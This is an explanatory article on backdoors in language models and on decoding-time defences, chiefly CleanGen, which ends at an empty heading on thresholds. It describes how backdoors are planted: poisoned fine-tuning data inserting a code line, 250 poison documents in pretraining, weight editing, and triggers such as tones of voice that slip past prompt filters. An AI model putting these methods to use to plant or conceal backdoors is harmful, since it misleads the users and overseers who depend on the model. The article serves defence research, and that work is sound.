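# Defending language models against backdoors during decoding, and the limits of this when the backdoor was planted in the weights

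## Backdoors in language models and where a defence can act

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has hidden in the model's parameters and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model answers normally on any other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The idea comes from image recognition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in 2017 digitally added stickers to stop signs in a classifier's training pictures, which taught it to misread stop signs with stickers.

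Some defences act while a suspect model runs and leave its parameters unchanged. Many of them work on the model's next-token probabilities.

### From probabilities to text

A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability $P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text.

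Suppose only three tokens can come next: A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. Greedy decoding is deterministic and always picks A. Because it looks only one step ahead, it can miss a very likely word that follows an unlikely one, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks A about six times in ten.

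Most systems adjust the distribution before they sample. Temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The three tokens get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that even the least likely token can still be sampled at any temperature above zero. Truncation methods prevent this for unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, A and B stay and C can no longer appear.

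None of these decoding rules can distinguish a token made probable by a backdoor from one that is probable for legitimate reasons. If a trigger raises the probability of the attacker's token to 0.99, greedy decoding always picks it and plain sampling picks it 99% of the time. A higher temperature lowers that figure but also makes ordinary answers more random. A decoding defence therefore needs other evidence that a token is suspect. *CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gets this evidence by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second model.

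### What a trigger does

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, built a harmless example of a backdoor, meant to make a model insert the line `print("pwned!")` into the Python code it wrote. They collected requests for Python code and had a stronger model answer them with an extra instruction to insert the line. Then they removed the instruction, leaving only the requests and answers. They used 520 of these pairs to replace 1% of the 52,000 examples used to fine-tune Alpaca, a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

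The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. Alpaca trained on clean data never produced it. On Java questions, the backdoored model produced it in 3.0% of answers. The coding score did not reveal the backdoor, since the backdoored model solved 12.8% of the problems and the clean one 9.8%. The trigger is a request for Python, so any user might set off the backdoor unknowingly.

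Other triggers are much narrower. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list among others:

- the meaningless word "cf" at the start of a film review;
- a whole sentence about having watched a 3D movie last weekend;
- exclamation marks where full stops should be;
- an exam question rewritten in mock-Shakespearean English;
- a combination of requests spread over several turns of a conversation.

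Who is likely to produce the trigger matters in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, distinguish backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that users trigger unknowingly, for instance by mentioning a politician. A nonsense word that only the attacker would use may never occur in a defender's test set. A common topic will occur there, but the resulting output may be a slanted opinion that no reader notices.

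Guessing triggers is a poor way to search for backdoors, because even a guess close to the real trigger can fail to activate the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested their backdoored models with phrases that resembled the real trigger, and the models behaved normally.

### Two ways of planting a backdoor

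In data poisoning, the attacker adds manipulated examples to the training data, and the developer's own training then plants the backdoor, as in the Python example. This takes surprisingly few examples. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

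These numbers may not carry over to subtler behaviours, because gibberish is easy to teach. But they mean we can no longer assume that a large training set dilutes a small amount of poison. Attackers could poison pretraining text because it comes largely from the public web, which outsiders can edit. They might also poison fine-tuning data by infiltrating the contractors who often supply it, though Souly and colleagues say the feasibility of that route is less well studied.

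In a weight-level attack, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, which requires a copy of the weights but no access to anyone's training data. *BadEdit* (2024) is the best-known example for language models. It relies on model editing, a technique developers use to correct single facts in a finished model. An edit makes a small change to the weights so that a chosen input pattern, which in an attack is the trigger, produces a chosen output. The edit is meant to leave the model's other answers unchanged.

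Whether an attacker poisons the training data or edits the weights directly, the backdoor ends up in the model's parameters, and anyone who copies the weights copies it too. The terms "data poisoning" and "weight-level attack" refer only to how the attacker planted the backdoor. The difference matters to a defender because searching the training data won't reveal a backdoor that the attacker added by editing the weights afterwards.

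Papers name and classify these attacks differently. Fendley and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure, which may include the data. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, classify model editing as an inference-time threat because the attacker starts from a clean, finished model, while Zhou and colleagues place it in the pretraining phase. Two papers that claim to stop "weight poisoning" may therefore address different attacks, so it helps to check what the attacker changed in each.

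### Where a defender can act

There are six points at which a defender can step in, and each demands a different kind of access.

| Point | What the defender does there | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filters out suspicious examples before training | The data and control over training |
| Weights | Inspects the parameters, or changes them to remove a backdoor (weight repair) | The weights, and often some clean data |
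| Input | Looks for a trigger in the prompt and removes it or refuses the prompt | The prompt; some methods also query the model |
| Activations | Looks for unusual internal states while the model processes the text | The weights, on a machine the defender controls |
| Decoding | Compares, replaces or blocks tokens as they appear | Token probabilities, in full or in part |
| Finished output | Checks the answer before it reaches the user | The text only |

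The last four rows are inference-time defences. They appeal to anyone who receives a ready-made model, which is a common position. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training, when the attack has already succeeded.

Acting earlier can work better where it is possible. Yan and colleagues tested two defences against their own attack. When they had ChatGPT rate the training examples and removed the poor ones, the trained model produced the Python line about as rarely as a clean model. Ending each prompt with a request for accurate, unbiased answers reduced the code insertion somewhat but did almost nothing against backdoors that slanted the model's opinions. Filtering, however, requires access to the training data.

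Such a defender's access to the model varies. A defender with the weights can read activations, compute every probability and change the model. One who has only the full distribution over the vocabulary at each step can still measure how it shifts when the prompt changes. Commercial services rarely offer that much. According to Wang and colleagues, most interfaces return only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so they designed ConfGuard to need only the probability of the top token at each step (the top-1 probability). *DualSentinel* (2026) assumes the same kind of interface, in which the defender receives the generated token and the top-k probabilities and must decide at each step whether to stop.

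A defender who has access only to text can either examine prompts and answers or probe the model from outside. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes one such probe. The tester sends a harmless prompt such as "How are you?" and feeds the model's output back to it as input, expecting a backdoored model to drift towards the patterns the attacker trained it on.

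### Why open-ended generation is harder to defend

Much of what researchers know about backdoor defences comes from classifiers. In the review by Abad and colleagues, over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image datasets. A classifier has a short list of possible outputs, and the attacker's target is one of them. The defender can change the input, for example by dropping words, and check whether the label stays the same, which can be a sign of a backdoor.

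A chatbot has no such list. An attacker may want a favourable mention of a brand, which can be worded in countless ways, so Li and colleagues rule out defences that need to know the unwanted content in advance. Harmless answers to the same question also vary, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a trigger. Running a classifier several times on altered inputs is quick, but a language model must generate hundreds of tokens on each run while the user waits.

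Wang and colleagues argue that a long output can also make a backdoor easier to detect, since a fixed target sentence produced with unusual confidence stands out in a way that a single label cannot. Backdoors that produce a fixed string are the easiest to defend against. Those that change the model's attitude are the hardest, but such open-ended behaviour is also harder to plant. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, tested five data-poisoning attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. On average, the attacks made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text in 96% of triggered cases, but slanted its free discussion of a topic in only 33%.

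### Attack success rate and clean performance

Nearly every paper reports two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that yield the attacker's desired output. Clean performance is how well the model does its normal work when no trigger is present, measured with a metric suited to the task.

Suppose testers send 200 requests containing the trigger to a coding assistant with a backdoor like the one above. The fixed string appears in 80 answers, so the ASR is 40%. The assistant also solves 62 of 100 ordinary programming tasks without the trigger. With a defence switched on, the string appears in 8 of the 200 answers, an ASR of 4%, but the assistant solves only 45 of the 100 tasks. Whether that is a good defence depends on how much the 17 lost tasks matter, so a paper that reports only the fall in ASR leaves out information needed to judge it.

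A third number, which is easy to forget, is how often the "attack" succeeds on a model with no backdoor. In the BackdoorLLM tests, the BadNets attack gave Mistral 7B an ASR of 89.8% when the goal was to make it comply with harmful requests, but the untouched model complied with 83.2% of the same triggered requests. A defence therefore cannot sensibly be expected to push the ASR to zero in this case. When the goal was a fixed refusal message, the ASR was 92.1% with the backdoor and 0.25% without it, so nearly all of the effect came from the backdoor.

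ASR also depends on how success is judged. For the Python line, a string search is enough. For slanted opinions, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the sentiment, so its errors affect the measured ASR. Defences that only flag inputs need false acceptance and false rejection rates instead, because they may stop a triggered request without changing any output.

### What a defender must settle first

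A defender's options depend on who could have planted the backdoor and at which stage. A company that fine-tunes a trusted model on purchased data is exposed to whoever wrote the data, but it holds that data and can filter it. A company that downloads a finished model from a public repository such as Hugging Face is worse placed, because its supplier may have poisoned the training set, edited the weights or done both. BackdoorLLM describes this route, in which an attacker trains a compromised model and uploads it for others to adopt. The provider of a hosted model can also be the attacker.

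A defender's options depend on their access to the model. Someone who downloads the model has the weights, and so can use every option in the table except the first. A customer of a hosted service cannot inspect the weights and may see only the top few probabilities, or only text. That customer cannot use a defence that needs full probabilities, regardless of its reported ASR.

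## Running CleanGen: replacing suspicious tokens with a reference model's

A high next-token probability is not evidence of a backdoor by itself, so CleanGen, which Li and colleagues presented at EMNLP in November 2024, compares the target model's probabilities with those of a reference model that the defender runs beside it. If both models give a token a high probability, the token is probably ordinary. If only the target model does, and the reference model gives the token a very low probability, a trigger in the prompt may be the reason.

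The comparison works only if the reference model lacks the target model's backdoor. The reference model can be weaker and can even contain another attacker's backdoor, but it must use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Otherwise, the two models would assign probabilities to different pieces of text.

### The suspicion score

For each token that the target model proposes, CleanGen computes a suspicion score:

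$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

Here $x_t$ is the proposed token at position $t$, and $x_{1:t-1}$ is the prompt and the reply so far. $P$ is the target model's probability and $P^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. Both models receive the same text, including any trigger.

CleanGen treats a token as suspicious when its score reaches a threshold α, which Li and colleagues set to 20. A token with a probability of 0.9 in the target model and 0.6 in the reference model scores 1.5, so CleanGen keeps it. If the reference model gave it a probability of 0.01 instead, it would score 90 and CleanGen would replace it. Since no probability can exceed 1, any token with a probability above 0.05 in the reference model scores below 20.

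Both probabilities should come from the models' distributions before any temperature adjustment. After adjustment to temperature zero, the target model's chosen token always has a probability of 1, so the score would become 1 divided by the reference probability. For example, a token with probability 0.10 in the target model and 0.04 in the reference model should score 2.5, which is too low to trigger replacement. Using the adjusted target probability gives 25, and CleanGen would replace the token unnecessarily.

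### One round of decoding

CleanGen could check every token as soon as it appears, but it saves time by checking several at once. The number of tokens per check is the prediction horizon, k. One round goes as follows:

1. The target model generates k tokens in the usual way. Each token takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the network.
2. The reference model processes all k tokens in a single forward pass, which gives its probability for each of them.
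3. CleanGen computes the suspicion scores and looks for the first token whose score is at least α.
4. If there is none, all k tokens stay in the reply. If there is one, CleanGen keeps the tokens before it and discards that token and all later ones. It then adds the token that the reference model predicts for the position.
5. The target model continues from the resulting text, and the next round begins.

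The rounds stop when the reply contains an end-of-text token or reaches the maximum length.

The second step needs only one pass because the tokens already exist. A model has to generate tokens one at a time, but it can compute the probabilities at all positions of an existing text in parallel. The same pass also gives the reference model's full distribution at the suspicious position, so picking the replacement takes no extra pass.

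CleanGen has to discard the tokens after the suspicious one because the target model generated them as a continuation of that token. The reference model also scored them as a continuation of it, so they can look harmless even when they belong to the attacker's text. Li and colleagues include this step in their written description but omit it from their pseudocode, where the loop runs through all k positions and then moves k tokens forward. Anyone implementing CleanGen from the paper should follow the written description.

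The default settings are α = 20, k = 4 and greedy decoding at temperature zero. Li and colleagues have published code that covers the five attacks in their experiment. One script generates replies with or without CleanGen, and another calculates the ASR. For three of the attacks, the ASR script needs an OpenAI key because a GPT model judges the replies.

CleanGen needs only the target model's proposed tokens and their probabilities, because the reference model supplies the replacements. In principle, it could also protect a hosted model if the provider returns those probabilities and lets the customer edit a partial reply and have the model continue from it. The customer would still need a reference model with the same tokenizer. Li and colleagues tested CleanGen only on open models that they could run themselves.

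### A triggered reply, token by token

Suppose the target model contains the Python backdoor, which adds the line `print("pwned!")` to Python code. A user asks for a function that adds two numbers. The reply already contains the line `def add(a, b):`, and CleanGen runs with its default settings. The probabilities below are invented, and the tokenization is simplified.

| Round | Proposed token | Target model | Reference model | Score | Outcome |
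|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total` | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 | Stays |
| 1 | `=` | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 | Stays |
| 1 | `a` | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | Stays |
| 1 | `+` | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | Stays |
| 2 | `b` | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.03 | Stays |
| 2 | new line | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.05 | Stays |
| 2 | `print` | 0.96 | 0.03 | 32 | Replaced with `return` |
| 2 | `(` | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | Discarded |
| 3 | `total` | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.03 | Stays |
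| 3 | new line | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 | Stays |
| 3 | `print` | 0.80 | 0.002 | 400 | Replaced with end of text |
| 3 | `(` | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | Discarded |

In round 1, the models differ most on `total`. The reference model gives a higher probability to a different way of writing the function, but the score of 4 is far below the threshold, so CleanGen keeps the target model's version.

In round 2, `print` scores 32. CleanGen discards it and adds `return`, the reference model's most likely token at that point. The opening bracket after `print` scores only 1.02, because a bracket nearly always follows `print` in Python. An implementation that followed the published pseudocode would keep the bracket and produce `return (`.

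The target model then resumes. The trigger is still in the prompt, so the backdoor raises the probability of `print` again after the next line break. This time the reference model predicts that the text ends there. The user receives a function that computes `total = a + b` and returns `total`, without the attacker's line.

CleanGen can still stop an attack after missing the first token of the attacker's text. If the reference model had given `print` a probability of 0.06 in round 2, the score would have been 16 and CleanGen would have kept the token. But in the next round, "pwned" would have had a reference probability close to zero, so CleanGen would have replaced it with something more ordinary from the reference model. The user would have seen a stray but harmless `print` command.

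A single replacement can also redirect a whole reply, because the target model continues from the text so far. Li and colleagues give an example where a user asks how to rob a cash register. The backdoored model's answer begins "To steal money from a cash register, you will need", but with CleanGen it begins with an apology and a refusal. Replacing a few words at the start was probably enough, since a model that has begun a refusal tends to finish it.

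### How much slower generation becomes

The example took 15 forward passes, 12 by the target model and three by the reference model, to produce 10 tokens, including the end-of-text token. Ordinary decoding would have needed 10 passes, so generation took about 1.5 times as long per token, if a pass takes equally long in both models.

Li and colleagues generalise this calculation. Let q be the probability that CleanGen replaces a given token, and assume that it is the same for every token and that replacements are independent of one another. A round always costs k + 1 passes. It yields one token if CleanGen replaces the first token, two if it replaces the second, and so on up to k. The expected number of tokens per round is

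$$E = 1 + (1-q) + (1-q)^2 + \dots + (1-q)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-q)^k}{q}$$

Dividing the passes by the tokens gives the expected time per token relative to ordinary decoding:

$$\text{time ratio} = \frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

Li and colleagues estimated q at 0.089 in their experiments. The table compares the formula's results for that value with the average ratios they measured.

| k | Passes per round | Expected tokens per round | Ratio from the formula | Measured average |
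|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.74 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.50 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.19 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.38 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.81 | 1.61 | 1.53 |
| 20 | 21 | 9.49 | 2.21 | 1.93 |

With k = 1, the reference model runs for every token, which doubles the number of passes regardless of q. With k = 20, it rarely runs, but a suspicious token early in a round wastes most of the target model's work in that round. The best value of k is 4 according to both the formula and the measurements.

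The measured averages rise and fall with the predictions but are always lower. One likely reason is that the formula assumes a reference pass takes as long as a target pass, when it probably took less time. The formula's minimum is (k + 1)/k, which is 1.25 for k = 4, but two of the five attacks had measured ratios of 1.19 and 1.21 at that setting. Some of the printed averages are also slightly off. For k = 20, the five separate ratios average 1.99, not the printed 1.93.

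The slowdown varies widely between attacks. At k = 20, generation took 1.19 times as long with the Python backdoor but 2.73 times as long with one of the chat backdoors. According to the formula, those ratios correspond to replacement probabilities of roughly 1.3% and 12%. The Python attack adds one short line to a longer program, so CleanGen replaces few tokens. It replaces far more when an attack changes the whole answer.

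Li and colleagues measured these times on 30 harmful prompts per attack. A deployed model mostly receives harmless prompts, and CleanGen usually replaces fewer tokens on those, so a longer horizon may be faster. If q were 0.02, the formula would give 1.29 for k = 4 and 1.20 for k = 10. A defender can find q by running CleanGen on a sample of real requests and counting the replacements.

The formula covers only time per token. The defender also has to keep both models in memory. For two 7-billion-parameter models stored at 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 28 GB. Both models also have to process the prompt, which adds a delay before the first token.

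### Results on five attacks

Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoored Llama variants with 7 billion parameters each. Two carried the virtual prompt injection (VPI) attacks of Yan and colleagues. One attack inserts the Python line, and the other makes the model speak negatively about Joe Biden. A third had undergone AutoPoison, which makes the model promote McDonald's. The last two carried Chat Backdoor, which makes a model answer questions about robbery when they accompany a question about banking. The two questions come in one message in the single-turn version and in successive messages in the multi-turn version.

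Li and colleagues made the reference model by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. Of these, 1,800 were ordinary conversations and 200 came from a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers.

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with CleanGen | MT-Bench score with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, negative about Biden | 35% | 2% | 5.07 |
| VPI, Python line | 45% | 0% | 5.11 |
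| AutoPoison, McDonald's | 20% | 0% | 6.07 |
| Chat Backdoor, multi-turn | 65% | 2% | 6.30 |
| Chat Backdoor, single-turn | 77% | 3% | 5.77 |

Li and colleagues compared CleanGen with five other defences, and CleanGen had the lowest ASR on every attack. Three of the others changed the weights: fine-tuning on the reference model's training data, pruning (setting many weights to zero), and pruning followed by fine-tuning. The fourth stored each weight in 4 bits, and the fifth was speculative decoding. Most of the five failed against the two chat attacks.

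These reductions are large and cover quite different kinds of unwanted output. The Biden result, with only 2% of replies still negative, matters most here because a slanted attitude has no fixed wording.

However, Li and colleagues tested each chat attack on only 100 triggered conversations, so the remaining ASRs of 2% and 3% represent two and three replies. The true rates could be as high as about 7% or 8%. GPT-3.5 judged the replies for the Biden attack and both chat attacks, so its mistakes also affect those three results.

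AutoPoison is also an unusual test of a backdoor defence because the attack is closer to a general bias than to a backdoor. In Li and colleagues' example, the model mentions McDonald's when a user asks what a polygon is, and the question contains no evident trigger. CleanGen can still remove the bias because its score depends only on the gap between the two models.

The last column of the table gives scores on MT-Bench, which measures ordinary usefulness. It asks questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and another language model marks the answers out of ten. Li and colleagues scored only the first answer in each conversation, because most of the backdoored models handled longer conversations poorly. They conclude that the models remained helpful.

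In tests without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. The share was usually higher on triggered prompts. The exception was the Python attack, where CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens on triggered prompts than on harmless ones, because the attacker's line was such a small part of the code.

A replacement rate below 5% still affects most long answers. At 2%, an answer of 200 tokens would contain four replaced tokens on average, and each one can change what follows. Li and colleagues read the answers to 40 MT-Bench questions for each of three models and compared them with the answers generated without CleanGen. The meaning had partly changed in seven answers for two of the models and eight for the third, or nearly one in five overall. Most of these answered open-ended questions about writing, role-play or the humanities, while answers in mathematics and science hardly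 changed. A changed answer is not necessarily worse, but a company that chose the target model for its style or specialist knowledge should compare such answers with and without CleanGen itself.

The size of the reference model is also unclear. Li and colleagues describe it as less capable than the target model, but all ten CleanGen results in the table above match those they list elsewhere for a reference model built on Llama with 13 billion parameters, nearly twice the size of the target models. A larger reference model may supply better replacement tokens and so raise the MT-Bench scores. The timings, however, suggest a smaller reference model, because a 13-billion-parameter model should take longer per pass than the target model. The quality and speed results may therefore come from different setups, so a defender should measure both on the same pair of models.

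### Why speculative decoding keeps the backdoor

Many systems already generate text with two models, but they do it for speed. In speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias published in 2023, a smaller draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all in a single pass. If the target model accepts most of them, it needs far fewer passes than it would to generate the text alone.

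CleanGen works much like speculative decoding. In both, one model proposes a few tokens, the other checks them in one pass, and the system throws away everything after the first rejected token. But CleanGen has the target model propose tokens and lets the reference model overrule it, whereas in speculative decoding the target model does the checking and its probabilities decide the result.

The checking rule ensures that the output follows the target model's distribution exactly. Let $p(x)$ be the target model's probability for token $x$ and $d(x)$ the draft model's. The system accepts a proposed token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/d(x))$. If it rejects the token, it draws a new one from the tokens for which $p(x)$ is larger than $d(x)$, in proportion to the difference. Acceptance produces token $x$ with probability $\min(d(x), p(x))$, and redrawing adds $\max(0, p(x) - d(x))$, which brings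 the total to $p(x)$.

Suppose that the Python backdoor gives `print` a probability of 0.90 and leaves 0.10 for `return`. A clean draft model gives `print` 0.02 and `return` 0.98. (These numbers are invented too.)

- The draft model proposes `return` 98% of the time. The system accepts it with probability 0.10/0.98, so `return` appears in the reply 10% of the time.
- The draft model proposes `print` 2% of the time, and the system always accepts it.
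- In the remaining 88% of cases the system has rejected `return`, and `print` is the only token it can draw instead.

In total, `print` appears 90% of the time, exactly as often as it would without the draft model. Under greedy decoding, the system accepts a draft token only if it is also the target model's most likely token, so the reply is what the target model would have written alone. CleanGen would give `print` a score of 0.90/0.02 = 45 and replace it with the reference model's `return`.

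Li and colleagues compared CleanGen with speculative decoding that used their reference model as the draft model and proposed three tokens per round. CleanGen had the lower attack success rate. A team that uses speculative decoding for speed should not count it as protection, even with a trustworthy draft model, because it is designed to reproduce the target model's probabilities, which contain the backdoor.

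### A later test on Llama 2

The results above come from the team that invented CleanGen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, tested it independently on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using the same threshold, horizon and greedy decoding. They planted three backdoors by poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data. The triggers were a combination of two words, a sentence structure and an emotional writing style, and each made the model produce a fixed sentence.

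| Trigger | ASR without defence | ASR with CleanGen | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words together | 89.95% | 0% | 18.91% | 18.95% |
| Sentence structure | 98.75% | 0% | 18.45% | 19.25% |
| Emotional style | 99.55% | 0% | 18.00% | 17.90% |

The result suggests that CleanGen does not depend on what the trigger looks like. It responds to the tokens that the backdoor makes likely, which were the same for all three triggers, rather than to the prompt's wording. A filter that searches prompts for odd words would miss a trigger that is a tone of voice.

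That also made the test easier in one respect, because the reference model gives at least one token in a fixed sentence a very low probability, and replacing that token can stop the model from finishing the sentence. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply closely resembled the whole target sentence, by an automatic similarity measure. A reply containing half the sentence might have counted as a failed attack, so some of the attacker's text may have remained even when the ASR was zero.

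Clean accuracy is the share of answers that closely resemble one example answer, so a good answer in different words does not count. Even an ordinary fine-tuned model without a backdoor scored only 18.40%. The figures show no sign of damage, but they could miss a decline in the roughly four-fifths of answers that do not match the example.

Liu and colleagues say their result depends on the defender having a trustworthy reference model suited to the same task, access to token probabilities during decoding, and enough computing power to check every token. In their test the reference model was a clean adapter, a small set of additional weights that fine-tuning produces. Someone who downloads a finished model for a specialised task may have no clean counterpart, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that CleanGen would work with a poorly matched reference model.

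## Choosing the reference model and the threshold

A defender who has no clean counterpart to the target model must find or build a reference model that uses the same tokenizer, predicts ordinary replies reasonably well and lacks the target's backdoor. The defender must also set the threshold α, the suspicion score at which CleanGen replaces a token.

### Building a reference model

Li and colleagues started from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on their 2,000 public examples to answer like an assistant. To find out how much the base model matters, they built reference models from four Llama models and tested each on all five attacks.

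| Base of the reference model | Highest ASR on any attack | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 5.58 |
| Llama 1, 13 billion | 3% | 5.66 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2% | 5.72 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2% | 5.96 |

The last column averages the scores for the five attacks. Without CleanGen, the five target models averaged 5.66.

The choice of base model hardly affects the ASR, but it does affect the quality of the replies. With the larger Llama 2 as the base, all five target models scored higher on quality with CleanGen than without it, probably because the reference model was better than they were and supplied some of the tokens. The amount of tuning data had little effect on the ASR, which was at most 4% with 1,000 examples and 2% with 3,000.

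A defender can therefore build a usable reference model with few resources, at least for general chat with a Llama model. Li and colleagues leave other architectures to future work.

### When the reference model is too weak

A high suspicion score can mean that the target model has learned something the reference model has not. Suppose a user asks a medical model which drug treats a rare disease, and the target model gives the correct name a probability of 0.95. A small reference model may spread its probability over dozens of drugs and give the correct one only 0.03. The score is about 32, so CleanGen replaces the right answer with the reference model's top prediction.

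*DualSentinel* reports this problem in tests of CleanGen as a detector. The reference model had 7 billion parameters for Llama targets but only 1.5 billion for Qwen targets. CleanGen detected most attacks on the Llama models but few on the Qwen models, and the paper attributes the poor Qwen results to the smaller reference model's limited ability. CleanGen also raised many false alarms, and it flagged every clean input on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters.

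That figure is less informative about CleanGen's normal use, in which it replaces tokens without flagging anything. If a single replacement triggered an alarm, about 98% of clean 200-token answers would be flagged at a replacement rate of 2%, although most of them might still be good.

In *CROW*, a paper on repairing backdoored models, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran CleanGen on ten backdoored versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Without a defence, these models scored between 1.00 and 4.43 on MT-Bench. With CleanGen, all ten scored between 4.81 and 4.93. The narrow range suggests that the reference model largely determined the quality of the answers. This helps when the backdoor has damaged the target model, but a defender who chose the target for its special skills may lose some of them.

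A weak second model does less harm in some other defences. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that records how often speculative decoding accepts the draft model's tokens. Its main setting also assumes a clean draft model, but a weak draft model only slows generation, because the target model still determines the text.

### When the reference model has a backdoor of its own

Nobody can prove that a downloaded model is clean. Wang and colleagues object that CleanGen requires a completely clean model with the same tokenizer vocabulary, which they consider a serious limitation in real deployments. Their own detector, ConfGuard, needs no second model.

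Li and colleagues agree that obtaining a provably clean model is impractical, so they allow the reference model to be compromised, as long as the attacker is not the one who compromised the target model. They tested this with the Python backdoor, the McDonald's attack and the single-turn Chat Backdoor, using a model with one of these as the target and a model with another as the reference. Four of the six combinations had an ASR of 0%. The other two, in which the reference model contained the Chat Backdoor, had ASRs of 4% and 5%.

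These results make sense, because a backdoor that promotes McDonald's should not give `print("pwned!")a high probability`. But they cover only the backdoor in the target model, and a backdoored reference model can also introduce its own attacker's text. Suppose the target model is clean and the reference model has the Python backdoor. After a line break, the target model proposes `return` with a probability of 0.90, but the reference model gives it only 0.02 and gives `print` 0.97. The score for `return` is 45, so CleanGen replaces a harmless token with the start of the attacker's line.

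Li and colleagues excluded the three combinations in which both models had the same backdoor, and they list this case among the limitations of their method. Their answer to the objection also does not solve the vocabulary problem. If only one developer uses a given tokenizer, the defender has to choose a reference model from the target model's own family, which makes it more likely that both models have the same backdoor.

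### Shared ancestry

The target and reference models can share a backdoor even if no attacker tampered with the reference directly. Suppose an attacker poisons the pretraining data of a base model or edits its weights before release. A company fine-tunes this base model into an assistant and publishes it. A defender who distrusts the assistant chooses the same base model for the reference because it has the right tokenizer, and fine-tunes it on 2,000 clean examples. The target and the reference now both descend from a backdoored checkpoint.

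The reference model is safe only if the defender's fine-tuning removes the backdoor. Li and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how often that might happen, because one of the defences they compared with CleanGen was fine-tuning the backdoored model itself with the same data and settings used for the reference model.

| Attack | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| VPI, negative about Biden | 35% | 26% |
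| VPI, Python line | 45% | 38% |
| AutoPoison, McDonald's | 20% | 0% |
| Chat Backdoor, multi-turn | 65% | 76% |
| Chat Backdoor, single-turn | 77% | 12% |

Three of the five backdoors survived largely intact. Min and colleagues found similar variation when they fine-tuned on 100 clean examples. One backdoor that made Llama 2 insult the user disappeared completely, while the ASR of another, which made it refuse requests, rose from 94.5% to 98.5%. All these attacks took place during instruction tuning. A backdoor from pretraining may be easier or harder to remove, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a reference model would inherit.

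Partially removing the backdoor from the reference model is not enough. Suppose the target model gives the attacker's token a probability of 0.96. If the reference model still gives it 0.70, the score is 1.4 and CleanGen keeps the token. If fine-tuning has reduced the reference probability to 0.06, the score is 16 and CleanGen still keeps it. CleanGen replaces the token only if the reference probability falls to 0.048 or lower.

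This also means testing the reference model for the backdoor can be misleading. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives a token a probability of 0.06 will almost never produce it, so the reference model's ASR could be zero. CleanGen would still let the target model produce the attacker's text.

Li and colleagues' target and reference models often shared an ancestor too, but it was clean. Attackers added the backdoors later by fine-tuning only the target models. A defender who doesn't know the target model's history can't assume that any backdoor was added this way.

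An earlier generation of the target's model family may provide a suitable reference model. Two of the target models descended from Llama 2, and a reference model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 reduced the attack success rate to zero on both. Llama 1 and Llama 2 share a tokenizer but not a checkpoint. They may still share training data, so poisoned web pages could have reached both. The defender's fine-tuning data carries a similar risk if the target model's developer used the same public dataset.

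### What the threshold guarantees

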